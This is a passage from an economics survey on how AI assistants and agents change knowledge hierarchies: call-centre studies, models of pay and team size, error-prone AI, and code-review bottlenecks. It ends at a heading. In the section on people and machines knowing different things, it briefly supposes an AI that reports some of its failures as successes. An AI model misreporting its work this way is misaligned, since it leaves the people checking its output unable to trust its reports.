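The company could train only a few agents at a time to use the assistant, so people on the same team got it in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how agents' results changed once they had the assistant with the results of agents who didn't have it yet. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats an hour, but their quality fell slightly and they resolved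 no more problems an hour. Agents who had the assistant from the start did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, cutting chat length by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems and 11 percent for the rarest. One would expect this in a knowledge hierarchy. Agents already know the common problems, and the assistant had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from. The moderately rare problems are just beyond what an agent would usually know, so she would otherwise have to look them up or refer them.

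Before agents had the assistant, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6 percent of chats. The rate then fell gradually by almost a quarter, to roughly 4.5 percent, and seems to have fallen most for the less skilled agents.

These are customers' requests, not agents' questions, and the researchers had no data on how many chats went to a manager. Customers may also have asked for a manager less often because agents were nicer to them. The assistant favoured sympathetic replies, and customers' messages became noticeably friendlier. The share of problems that agents resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. That share should have risen more if agents had learned to solve many problems they couldn't solve before.

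There is some evidence that agents did learn. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had usually followed its advice. But breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

### Newer assistants

More recent studies cover better tools but measure escalation differently or less directly. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, of an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions to the human agents. Agents worked faster and got better ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The agents who had the best ratings beforehand got worse ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because the tool disrupted how they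 handled several chats at once. As at the software company, the average agent handled problems faster without clearly solving more of them.

A second Taobao experiment measured escalation directly, but from a machine to a worker. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent handle some standard chats while human workers supervised it and took over when it failed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 302 workers who had this arrangement with 345 who handled every chat themselves. When the AI couldn't solve a technical problem, workers took over without any loss of quality. When an algorithm passed a chat to a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings fell, and workers sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Workers did better when they stepped in earlier on their own initiative.

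In the basic theory, a failed attempt doesn't make a problem harder for the next person to solve. That may be true of a bent shaft, but an angry customer is clearly harder to help after someone else has failed. The experiment did show a gain like the one in Colombia. Workers who supervised the AI gave more attention to the chats it couldn't take, switching away from them less often.

Two other studies suggest that AI may reduce workers' need for help. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial company that used AI feedback to guide the training of call-centre agents. Calls became 10 percent shorter, and newer agents improved more because they put clients on hold less. Agents often put clients on hold to look for an answer, so they may have needed less help, but the study doesn't show whether they had been asking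 managers. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that people who use language models for work tasks are less inclined to ask colleagues for help. They may have fewer questions, or they may prefer to ask a machine that can't think less of them, since many people are reluctant to ask for help. The finding is also about what people intend to do, which may differ from how often they ask.

### Pay and the number of managers

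The theory predicts that workers who know more will earn more and that each manager can support more of them. Neither main study could test this. The Colombian agency pays by a fixed scale, and trained workers got no larger raises than anyone else. But they were twice as likely to get a temporary promotion over the next three years (57 percent against 28 percent), which suggests that the agency valued what they had learned. No trained workers had left by the end of 2022, but only 14 frontline workers left at all, so there was about a one in six chance of this happening even if training had no effect on who left.

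Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay at the software company. Managers there thought bonuses had probably risen, but warned that firms tend to raise targets once too many people meet them.

Both workplaces are also unusual. The agency is a prestigious employer that people rarely leave, so it keeps the benefit of any training it pays for. A firm with higher turnover might lose trainees to competitors or have to pay them more. Espinosa and Stanton think the benefit to managers is more likely to carry over to other employers than the large gain in the workers' output. The software company had a fairly stable product, and an assistant trained on old chats might give outdated advice where products change quickly. Neither study can show what happens to wages across a whole market when every firm has such an assistant, which is the subject of the next section.

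The researchers didn't test how the number of managers would change at either employer. The agency kept its headcount the same, and there was no data on how the software company might later redesign its jobs. At the software company, requests for a manager fell by a quarter per chat, but agents with the assistant handled about 15 percent more chats an hour, so requests per hour of an agent's work fell by only about 14 percent. A manager with the same team would therefore gain less time than the drop per chat suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer agent hours. If it cut hours by that much instead, requests would fall faster than the number of agents, and each manager could take a somewhat larger team. But managers there also spend time coaching, and the study didn't measure whether they coached less.

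Stanton said in an interview that a firm that doubled everyone's skill would almost surely need fewer managers (Rand 2026, *Why Training Employees Pays Off Twice*). That follows from the theory if managers only answer questions. But the agency's managers had other valuable work to do, so an employer in the same position might prefer to keep them. Espinosa and Stanton also cite a 2023 study of a carmaker by Adhvaryu and colleagues, in which training assembly workers for a change of product led to fewer layers. The explanation there was almost the opposite, though, because senior people had to be closer to the line during the change to help quickly.

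## What happens when AI can do the job of a worker or a solver?

The assistant at the software company advised the people who did the work, but AI agents can also do the work themselves. Once every firm can rent such agents, pay changes even at firms that don't use them. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to the two-layer market described earlier and work out who becomes a worker, who becomes a solver, and what each earns.

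### Five kinds of firm

The people in the model are the same as before. Each can solve a fixed share z of problems, and a question takes up a share h of a solver's day. The new ingredient is computing power. One unit runs one agent for a day, and every agent has the same knowledge, z_AI, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent can do exactly what a person with that knowledge can do. Firms can now choose between five arrangements:

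- a person working alone
- an agent working alone
- a human solver with human workers
- a human solver with AI workers
- an AI solver with human workers

No firm puts AI in both layers, because an AI solver couldn't solve anything that had defeated an AI worker.

*Autonomous* AI can both do production work and give advice, while *non-autonomous* AI can only advise. As an example of autonomous AI in use, Ide and Talamàs cite Klarna, a payments company that used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer-service jobs. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, is non-autonomous. Many products fall in between. For example, the AI legal assistant Harvey can review documents but can't argue a case in court.

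AI is *basic* if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and *advanced* if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. The dividing line is 0.764 when knowledge is spread evenly and h is 1/2, as in the earlier example. The calculations below use a basic AI that can solve 42.5 percent of problems and an advanced one that can solve 85 percent.

### How AI differs from cheaper communication or more workers

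Easier communication always moves people out of solving and into production, as in the earlier example. Easier learning lets people know more but doesn't give them more time to work. An AI agent supplies both knowledge and working time, and can move people in either direction.

Like AI, immigration and offshoring add working time. But people in a large group differ in how much tacit knowledge they have, and each person can use hers in only one place at a time. Once a developer has trained a model, firms can run it on all the computing power they can rent. AI can therefore add an enormous number of identical agents with the same level of knowledge, which no group of immigrants or foreign workers could do. An AI that gives advice but can't produce anything has no counterpart in immigration.

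### What an agent costs

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents have to work alone. An agent working alone finishes z_AI jobs a day, and the rent of an agent equals z_AI. If the rent were lower, firms could make a profit by renting more agents, and competition would push it up. If the rent were higher, nobody would rent agents to work alone, and owners with idle computers would lower it.

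A person who knows exactly as much as the AI can't charge more than an agent, so she earns z_AI too. With the basic AI, her pay falls from 0.58 to 0.425. She loses however good the AI is, because before AI she earned more in a team than she could have alone.

### Basic AI turns workers into solvers

When AI agents can solve 42.5 percent of problems, they become the best workers available, so the best solvers supervise them. Each of these solvers can supervise 3.48 agents, by the earlier formula for team size. A solver who can solve a share z of problems earns 3.48 × (z − 0.425), because each agent on her team finishes z jobs a day and costs 0.425.

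Anyone who knows more than the AI now works alone or becomes a solver, because firms can rent AI workers for less than that person would accept. People who know less than the AI remain workers, and in this case they all have human solvers. Answering their questions takes a fraction h(z_AI − ½z_AI²) = 0.167 of the population.

It remains to find b, the knowledge of the weakest solver. She earns exactly b, which is what she would make alone. From her up to the best solver who helps people, pay rises by 0.425. (A solver's pay rises with her knowledge at a rate equal to her team size, and adding this up over these solvers gives the range of knowledge that their workers cover.) The best of these solvers, at b + 0.167, must earn the same whether she helps people or supervises agents:

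b + 0.425 = 3.48 × (b + 0.167 − 0.425)

This gives b = 0.533. The weakest solver has two workers who know nothing. Together they finish 2b jobs. She earns b and the workers split the rest, so each earns b/2, or about 0.27. Before AI, such a worker earned 0.36.

The table shows what people do before and after the arrival of each AI.

| Share of people who are | Before AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
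|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a human solver | 76% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Workers with an AI solver | – | – | 35% |
| Working alone | – | 11% | – |
| Solvers who help people | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Solvers who supervise agents | – | 30% | 5% |

With the basic AI, nearly a quarter of all people move from production into solving. AI agents are cheap workers that need help, so the best solvers leave their human teams to supervise them. The remaining human workers have to turn to the newly promoted solvers, who know less than the ones who left.

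The evidence that this is already happening is anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey by Litera, a company that sells legal technology, in which lawyers who handle mergers said that automating document review let junior lawyers do more complex work. They also cite Beane and Anthony's study of investment banks, in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to bring them together. Both cases fit the model, but neither shows what happened to pay.

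### The match effect and the share effect

AI changes a person's pay by changing whom she works with, which Ide and Talamàs call the match effect, and how the team divides its output, which they call the share effect.

The match effect of basic AI lowers the pay of a worker who knows nothing. Her solver could once solve 76 percent of problems and can now solve only 53 percent, so the worker finishes fewer jobs. If she still received 47 percent of their value, as she did before, her pay would fall to 0.25. The share effect raises it to 0.27 by giving her half the value, because the weakest solvers no longer earn more than they would make alone.

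The share effect is much stronger for someone who can solve every problem. She used to have 8.5 workers, who cost her 0.81 each, and she kept 0.19 per job. Now she has only 3.5 agents, but they cost 0.425 each and she keeps 0.575 per job, so her pay rises from 1.58 to 2.0.

She earns 2.0 however good the AI is. She can answer two questions a day, and each answer rescues a job. The jobs that agents finish without help bring in just enough to cover their rent, so she keeps the full value of the two she rescues. With a better AI, each agent asks less often, so she can support a larger team, but each agent also costs more to rent. Human workers were scarce enough to claim part of the value of the two rescued jobs.

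With the basic AI, everyone below about 0.61 (about three people in five) earns less than before, and everyone above it earns more. Average pay rises from 0.69 to 0.76.

Ide and Talamàs prove that some of the most knowledgeable people always gain from AI, as long as people know something the AI doesn't. Some of the least knowledgeable gain too, but only if the AI is good enough. In this example, the least knowledgeable person's wage is half the share of problems that the weakest solver can solve, and the AI is the weakest solver once it can solve two-thirds of problems. She therefore gains only if the AI can solve more than 71 percent. That is just below the dividing line of 76.4 percent, so the best basic AIs would help her too.

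### Advanced AI turns solvers into workers

An AI that can solve 85 percent of problems costs 0.85 a day. Before AI, a human solver with the same knowledge earned 1.00, so firms can now get the same help for less. A worker who knows nothing refers every job and uses half a day of an AI solver's time for each, which costs 0.425. She finishes 0.85 of a job a day and keeps the other 0.425. More generally, a worker with an AI solver earns

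z_AI × [1 − h(1 − z)]

because she pays for only as much of its time as she uses. For the worker who knows nothing, both effects are now good, since she has a better solver than before and also keeps a larger share of the output.

Human solvers who know less than the AI can't compete with it, so those with knowledge between 0.764 and 0.85 move from solving to production. The remaining solvers have larger teams than before, because their workers are now either AI agents or more knowledgeable people. A solver who supervises agents has 13 of them.

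The losses are now in the upper middle, where nearly everyone between about 0.63 and 0.95 earns less than before AI. People below that range and the top 5 percent earn more. The person exactly at 0.85 loses the most, with earnings falling from 1.00 to 0.85.

The highest pay is 4.4 times the lowest before AI, 7.5 times with the basic AI and 4.7 times with the advanced one. 杨, 陈 and 姜 (2026), in *当 AI 越来越聪明* ("As AI gets smarter and smarter"), a report from ShanghaiTech University, solve the same model for a series of increasingly capable AIs. They likewise conclude that basic AI may widen inequality and that the widening slows once AI can give high-quality advice.

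### When AI can only advise

Suppose now that AI agents can't do production work, because they aren't capable of it or because the law forbids it, and are useful only when a person asks them something. There is more computing power than people's questions require, so some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero. A worker who knows nothing then keeps everything she produces with the AI's help, which is 0.425 with the basic AI and 0.85 with the advanced one.

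Workers won't use an AI adviser that solves too few problems, even if it is free. A worker who knows nothing can already earn 0.36 with a human solver, so she gains nothing from an AI that can solve less than 36 percent of problems.

The table compares pay in all the cases.

| Knowledge | Before AI | Basic, autonomous | Basic, advice only | Advanced, autonomous | Advanced, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
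| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

People at the bottom do best when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. Autonomous AI is best for people at the top, since an AI adviser does no routine work for them and may compete with them as solvers. In this example, an AI adviser leaves them worse off than they were before AI, though Ide and Talamàs show that this isn't true in general.

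They use this contrast to explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. Experiments such as the one with customer-support agents mostly tested AI advisers, and they find that AI helps the least skilled workers most. Some studies of job adverts suggest that AI helps experts and replaces beginners, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. A later section covers that evidence.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. In slides from November 2025, Ide and Talamàs say only that the two groups of studies "arguably" concern different kinds of AI, and they call for researchers to measure a system's autonomy as well as its knowledge.

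### Output, equality and the owners of computers

Total output is always higher when AI is autonomous, because agents that would otherwise be idle can work. With three agents for every person, an economy using the basic AI finishes 2.04 jobs per person if agents can work on their own and 0.70 if they can only advise. With the advanced AI, the figures are 3.26 and 0.87. Ide and Talamàs conclude that a government deciding whether to restrict AI's autonomy has to choose between more output and more equal pay.

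The choice also affects average pay. In the table, people earn 0.71 on average with the advanced AI if it is autonomous and 0.87 if it can only advise. Autonomy nearly quadruples output, but the owners of computing power receive all of the extra output and some of what people would otherwise have earned. Average pay with autonomous AI is also lower when the AI is advanced than when it is basic, because the advanced AI costs twice as much to rent. Whether people as a whole gain from autonomy therefore depends on who owns the computers and how governments tax them. Total output is so much higher with autonomy that taxes and transfers could in principle leave everyone better off.

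In their 2026 follow-up, *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamàs argue that only countries that host the computers AI runs on can regulate its autonomy in a meaningful way. Most of that computing power is in advanced economies, especially the United States. The paper studies a world with an advanced economy, which specialises in solving, and an emerging one, which specialises in routine work. According to Ide and Talamàs's own summary, basic AI reduces offshoring and sophisticated AI increases it, presumably because basic AI competes with the routine work that poorer countries export, while sophisticated AI can help the people who do it.

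The same AI can also have opposite effects in two countries that don't form international teams. In the earlier offshoring example, the most knowledgeable southerner could solve 40 percent of problems. Before the border opened, southerners who could solve more than about 28 percent were solvers, and the rest were workers. An AI that could solve 35 percent of problems would be advanced in the South, where it would push people into production, but basic in the North, where it would push people into solving.

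### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-layer limit matters most when AI can only advise. Under this limit, a worker can ask for help only once, so she has to choose between the AI and a person. With the basic AI, only the least knowledgeable 10 percent choose the AI, although it is free and more knowledgeable than 42.5 percent of people. This seems unrealistic, since most people with a free assistant would try it first and then ask a colleague.

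Suppose people can consult the AI without taking up anyone's time. Everyone who could solve less than 42.5 percent of problems alone then works as if she could solve 42.5 percent, much as if learning up to that point had become free. With one layer of human solvers above them, someone who knows nothing earns 0.56 instead of 0.425. Someone who knows everything earns 1.64 instead of 1.56 because her workers need less help, and this is more than she earned before AI. The least knowledgeable still prefer an AI adviser and the most knowledgeable still prefer autonomous AI, but an adviser no longer makes the most knowledgeable worse off.

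Ide and Talamàs report that, with autonomous AI, the same conditions determine whether people at the top and bottom gain, regardless of the number of layers. The amounts in the table would change, because a third layer could already be profitable in this example before AI.

Another assumption is that helping an agent takes a solver as long as helping a person. The pay of 2.0 at the top depends on this. If each question from an agent took more than about 63 percent of a day, instead of half a day, someone who knows everything would earn less from supervising agents than the 1.58 she earned before AI. That could easily happen if she also had to check work that the agents wrongly thought they had finished. The next section covers AI that makes mistakes.

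The economic model includes only one AI because firms can run any AI on the same computers. If two AIs need the same computing power, firms have no reason to use the worse one. By contrast, a less knowledgeable person can't transfer her working hours to a more knowledgeable one. Ide and Talamàs show that a weaker AI can still be worth using if it needs much less computing power. For example, if a weaker AI can solve 60 percent of problems with a third of the computing power that the advanced AI needs, it finishes more than twice as many jobs per unit of computing power when working alone.

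With two AI models, firms could also build a hierarchy without people by putting a small model in the lower layer and a large one above it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) allows AI agents to form their own firms. In that paper's model, firms may at first shrink as AI improves, because human managers can do more with agents. Once agents coordinate with each other well enough, the market can switch suddenly to one giant AI firm. Ide and Talamàs's model can't produce this result, because its agents can't be part of a team without a person.

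*Organizing Intelligence* also drops Ide and Talamàs's assumption that knowledge lies on a single scale. In their model, an AI that can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one, so it is either better or worse than a person at everything. The next section covers AI with more uneven abilities.

### When AI knows everything, or the work runs out

Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that can solve every problem. Its agents never need help, so nobody can earn money by supervising them, and the most knowledgeable people are necessarily worse off. In the example, an agent costs 1, and a person who also knows everything can't earn more than that, so her pay falls from 1.58 to 1. Someone who knows nothing earns 0.5 by the formula for workers with AI solvers, more than she earned before AI or with the 85 percent AI.

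The fall at the top is abrupt. When AI can solve 99.9 percent of problems, someone who knows everything still earns 2.0, by supervising 2,000 agents. When it can solve them all, she earns 1. The reason is that a solver who supervises agents earns

(1/h) × (z − z_AI)/(1 − z_AI)

where the fraction is the share of the AI's unsolved problems that she can solve. Someone who knows everything can solve all of them until there are none left. A real expert can't solve everything, so her pay would start to fall earlier. If she can solve only half of the problems that defeat the AI, supervising agents earns her 1.0, even though the AI is still far from perfect.

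In another extension, there is more computing power than work to do. In the model so far, everyone was employed because there were more jobs than people and agents could handle. If jobs are scarce, giving one to a person who is less likely than an agent to finish it wastes the job. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people work on the problems it can't solve. In the example, 42.5 percent of people would be out of work with the basic AI and 85 percent with the advanced one.

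Ide and Talamàs quoted a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described agents that could work on a task for hours, days or weeks. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So the autonomous case is more relevant than the advisory one for work done on a computer, and in software the AI is probably advanced rather than basic. The advisory case still applies where the law or clients require a person to do the work, as in court.

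No AI can yet solve every problem, but models have begun to solve problems in mathematics that no human expert could. In such fields, an expert's pay depends more on what share of the AI's failures she can fix than on how much she knows.

The economy as a whole doesn't seem to be running out of work for AI agents, because firms still pay a lot for computing power, which would be nearly free if much of it had no productive use. A single occupation can run out much sooner. A call centre gets only as many calls as its customers make, so if AI agents can handle nearly all of them, most of the people who used to answer calls will have to find other work.

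## What changes when AI makes mistakes or knows different things from people?

The AI agents in the previous section either solved a problem or recognised that they couldn't. Real language models also give wrong answers that look just like right ones, and often only someone who knows the subject can tell them apart. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) model a firm with one layer of workers and one of solvers, whose AI makes such errors. The firm has someone check everything the AI produces, because a mistake that reached a client could cost far more than the job is worth. The firm therefore still has to pay for some of the knowledge that AI seems to replace.

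### Four places to put AI

The firm can use AI to replace people or to assist them, in either layer:

- AI can replace workers on the easiest jobs. The workers check its output, redo whatever is wrong and do the remaining jobs themselves.
- It can assist workers with problems they couldn't solve alone. They can't judge answers that go beyond their own knowledge, so solvers check those.
- It can replace solvers as the first place to take a question. Solvers check the answers and deal with questions the AI can't handle.
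- It can assist solvers by shortening each consultation. When it makes a mistake, the solver has to start again.

One product can do more than one of these. GitHub Copilot replaces a worker when it writes a whole block of code and assists her when it makes suggestions as she types.

Suppose a question takes half a solver's day, as in the earlier examples. Checking an AI answer takes 0.3 of a day, redoing a job takes a worker 0.8 of a day, and the AI is wrong one time in ten. A person who knows nothing costs the firm 0.25 of a finished job per day, and one who knows everything costs 0.65. The AI can do the easiest half of jobs, supply half the knowledge a worker lacks, answer the easier half of all questions, or halve the length of a consultation. The table shows the firm's best arrangement for 100 jobs a day.

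| Use of AI | Workers | Problems a worker can solve unaided | Solvers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41% | 30 | 3.4 |
| Replaces workers | 69 | 59% | 21 | 3.4 |
| Assists workers | 100 | 35% | 28 | 3.6 |
| Replaces solvers | 100 | 28% | 33 | 3.1 |
| Assists solvers | 100 | 24% | 23 | 4.4 |

When AI replaces workers, the firm wants the remaining ones to know more. Each job now takes 0.69 of a worker's day instead of a full day, so employing knowledgeable workers costs less per job, while their knowledge saves solvers as much time as before. Workers must also know at least as much as the AI to check its work. A more reliable AI makes the firm want workers who know even more, because workers spend less time redoing jobs and the firm needs fewer of them.

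The other three uses have the opposite effect. They make it cheaper to get help with a problem, so the firm hires workers who know less. When AI answers questions in place of solvers, these workers ask so much more often that the firm in the example needs more solvers than before, mainly to check the AI's answers. The firm still gains because it saves more on workers' pay than it spends on the extra solvers. Once a firm uses AI this way, expanding the range of questions the AI can answer doesn't change how much workers should know, because each answer still takes the same time to check.

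### When is unreliable AI worth using?

Let v be the time it takes to check an answer, d the time to redo a job, h the helping cost and e the AI's error rate. The conditions for using AI are then:

- to replace workers: v + de < 1, so that checking and redoing take less time than doing the job
- to assist workers or replace solvers: v + he < h, so that checking and correcting take less time than answering the question
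- to assist solvers: e must be lower than the share of consultation time that the AI saves

Replacing solvers also requires the AI to know enough. In the example, it must know how to solve more than about 35 percent of problems. If the AI attempts jobs that the firm's existing workers couldn't check, the firm has to hire people who know more, which makes replacing workers harder to justify.

In the example, an AI that replaces workers on jobs they understand is worth using even if it is wrong 87 percent of the time. That limit seems far too high. It follows from assuming that checks always catch mistakes, so errors only waste time. The 40 percent limit for assisting workers or replacing solvers depends on the same assumption.

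Xu and colleagues conclude that the span of control first narrows and then widens as AI improves, wherever the firm uses it. When AI replaces workers, it at first reduces their number faster than the number of solvers. Later, the remaining workers know so much that they rarely ask for help, so each solver can support more of them. In the paper's example, the span falls from 3.4 to 3.25 when AI does 30 percent of jobs, and reaches 5.2 when it does 80 percent. Once AI does about 96 percent, the firm does best to hire workers who can solve every problem, so it no longer needs solvers.

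In the other cases, the firm at first hires workers who know less and ask more questions. Eventually, the time AI saves on each question outweighs the time added by the extra questions.

The model's formulas imply that no single firm would see this pattern in all four cases. Replacing workers narrows the span at first only if workers could previously solve fewer than half of their problems, while assisting either layer narrows it at first only if workers could solve more than half. Replacing solvers always narrows the span if the firm adopts AI as soon as that becomes worthwhile.

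The narrowing can also be too small to notice, and it can happen without the firm adding solvers. When AI does 30 percent of the jobs in the example, the firm has cut its solvers from 30 to 25, but it has cut a slightly larger share of its workers. Xu and colleagues use the early narrowing to help explain why some firms have hired fewer juniors while keeping senior staff (see the next section).

### When people and machines know different things

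Xu and colleagues still put all problems on a single scale of difficulty, while *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) uses two. For example, an AI might know more metallurgy than the machine shop's engineer but less about the shop's machines. A problem may require both kinds of knowledge, and neither the engineer nor the AI can solve it alone without enough of each.

In an example based on one of Ide and Talamàs's proofs, an engineer and an AI can both solve 10 of 100 problems. Only the AI can solve another 30, only the engineer can solve 20, and neither can solve the other 40. Working alone, the engineer solves 30 percent of the problems she attempts. If the AI tries every problem first, it passes on 60, and she can solve 20 of those, or 33 percent. She handles no more problems than before, but the ones she gets are slightly better suited to what she knows.

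This couldn't happen if knowledge lay on a single scale. An AI that knew less than the engineer would remove only problems she could have solved, so the ones that reached her would be harder than average. Referring problems to her would then be worthwhile only because answering takes less time than doing a whole job. Ide and Talamàs remove that advantage by assuming that each referral takes as long as a job, a simplification that isolates the effect of selection. If a referral took half a day, she could handle two a day and would earn 0.67 of a finished job instead of 0.33.

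Ide and Talamàs also assume for most of the paper that the AI goes first. If the engineer went first, she would pass on 70 problems. The AI could solve 30 of them, or 43 percent, compared with its usual 40 percent, and she would earn 0.32. Both orders beat working separately under the same condition, which is that the engineer and the AI tend to fail on different problems. In those cases, the model's formulas imply that she always earns more if the AI goes first, because computing power is plentiful and her time is scarce.

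But an AI that goes first has to detect its own failures. If it reported some of them as successes, the engineer would either miss them or have to check everything, and much of the advantage could disappear. Neither model covers an AI that both makes hidden mistakes and knows things its checker doesn't.

### Improving AI where it is weak or strong

As AI improves, the engineer's pay depends on which problems stop reaching her. When computing power is plentiful, her pay equals the share of referred problems that she can solve.

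| Change in the AI | Problems referred | Problems she can solve | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Metallurgy improves: solves 5 that neither could | 55 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of machines improves: solves 24 that neither could and 8 that only she could | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge of machines improves: solves 4 that neither could and 4 that only she could | 52 | 16 | 0.31 |

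AI progress in metallurgy, where the AI is already stronger than she is, always helps her because it removes only problems she would have failed to solve. Progress on machines, where the AI is weaker, also removes problems she could solve. It can still raise her pay if it removes a larger share of the problems that waste her time than of the ones she can solve.

The result changes if she can combine her knowledge with the AI's. Suppose 30 of the 40 problems neither could solve alone need only the AI's knowledge of metallurgy and her knowledge of machines. Together they can now solve 50 of the 60 referred problems, so she earns 0.83. If the AI then makes the larger improvement in the table, she can help with only 18 of the 28 problems that remain, and her pay falls to 0.64. When knowledge combines perfectly, improving the AI where it is weak always lowers her pay, because every problem it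 takes over is one she was helping to solve.

Most work probably lies in between. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that AI tools tended to succeed or fail outright and were bad at producing partial progress. That would make it hard to combine their knowledge with a person's, though his observation may already be out of date. Whether knowledge can be combined also affects what is worth learning. If the engineer can combine her knowledge with the AI's, studying metallurgy is pointless unless she comes to know more of it than the AI does. If she can't, she still needs metallurgy for the problems the AI passes to her.

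A common way to measure what people contribute is to compare a person using AI with the AI alone. In the example, AI alone solves 40 percent of problems, and the engineer raises this to 60 percent. After the larger improvement, she raises it only from 72 to 84 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, although her pay rises. To find the value of her time when the AI goes first, we divide the gap by the AI's failure rate. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2025 experiment by Merali, with more than 500 professionals and 13 AI models, in which better models narrowed the gap. By this reasoning, the narrower gap doesn't show that people's time became less valuable.

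### Is checking the bottleneck?

Software is a good place to look for a shortage of checkers, because AI now writes much of the code and companies record who reviews it. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the company adds it to the product.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

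The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by automating more of the checking.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

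The company checked less, whereas the firm in Xu and colleagues' model would have kept enough knowledgeable people to check everything. It didn't have to withdraw a larger share of changes afterwards, so the software may have caught what people used to catch. But withdrawals are a crude measure of quality, and some mistakes take longer to appear than the study lasted.

Code review also differs from a referral because a programmer sends her code when she thinks it is finished, whereas a worker refers a problem she knows she can't solve. If AI makes the programmer more productive, reviewers get more work even when she needs no help. More productive programmers took up more of other people's time, while better-informed workers in the Colombian agency and the call centre took up less.

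Managers at the company increased their coding the most, by about 86 percent, though many had written little code before. This is the opposite of Garicano's result that problem solvers should stop producing altogether. AI may have made it easier for managers to do some production work between other duties.

Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those written with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

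### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
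|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Recorded changes to code (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so one is a poor substitute for the other. At that value, even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

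Most of the drop comes before developers submit their code for review, between lines of code and commits. A shortage of reviewers could help explain only the later drop, from 2.5 times for pull requests to 1.3 times for releases. But people also have to decide what to build and when to release it, and some of the extra code may be less useful. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps at varying rates, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that writing code is no longer the main constraint than it gives for what the constraint is now.

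The two studies are compatible. The company in He and colleagues' study kept accepting most pull requests because it reduced human review, so a shortage of checkers led to less thorough checking instead of a queue. Demirer and colleagues also point out that their stages follow the order of production, while the layers of a knowledge hierarchy differ in what people know. A release manager, for example, works at a later stage than the programmer but doesn't necessarily know more.

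How many checkers a firm needs depends on how easily it can test the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs that a computer can verify with open-ended research, where the firm must either trust whoever did the work or pay for labour-intensive oversight. When a computer can verify the work, v is close to zero and the checker doesn't need to be an expert, so Xu and colleagues' argument for keeping knowledgeable workers largely no longer applies.

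### Can machines form a knowledge hierarchy?

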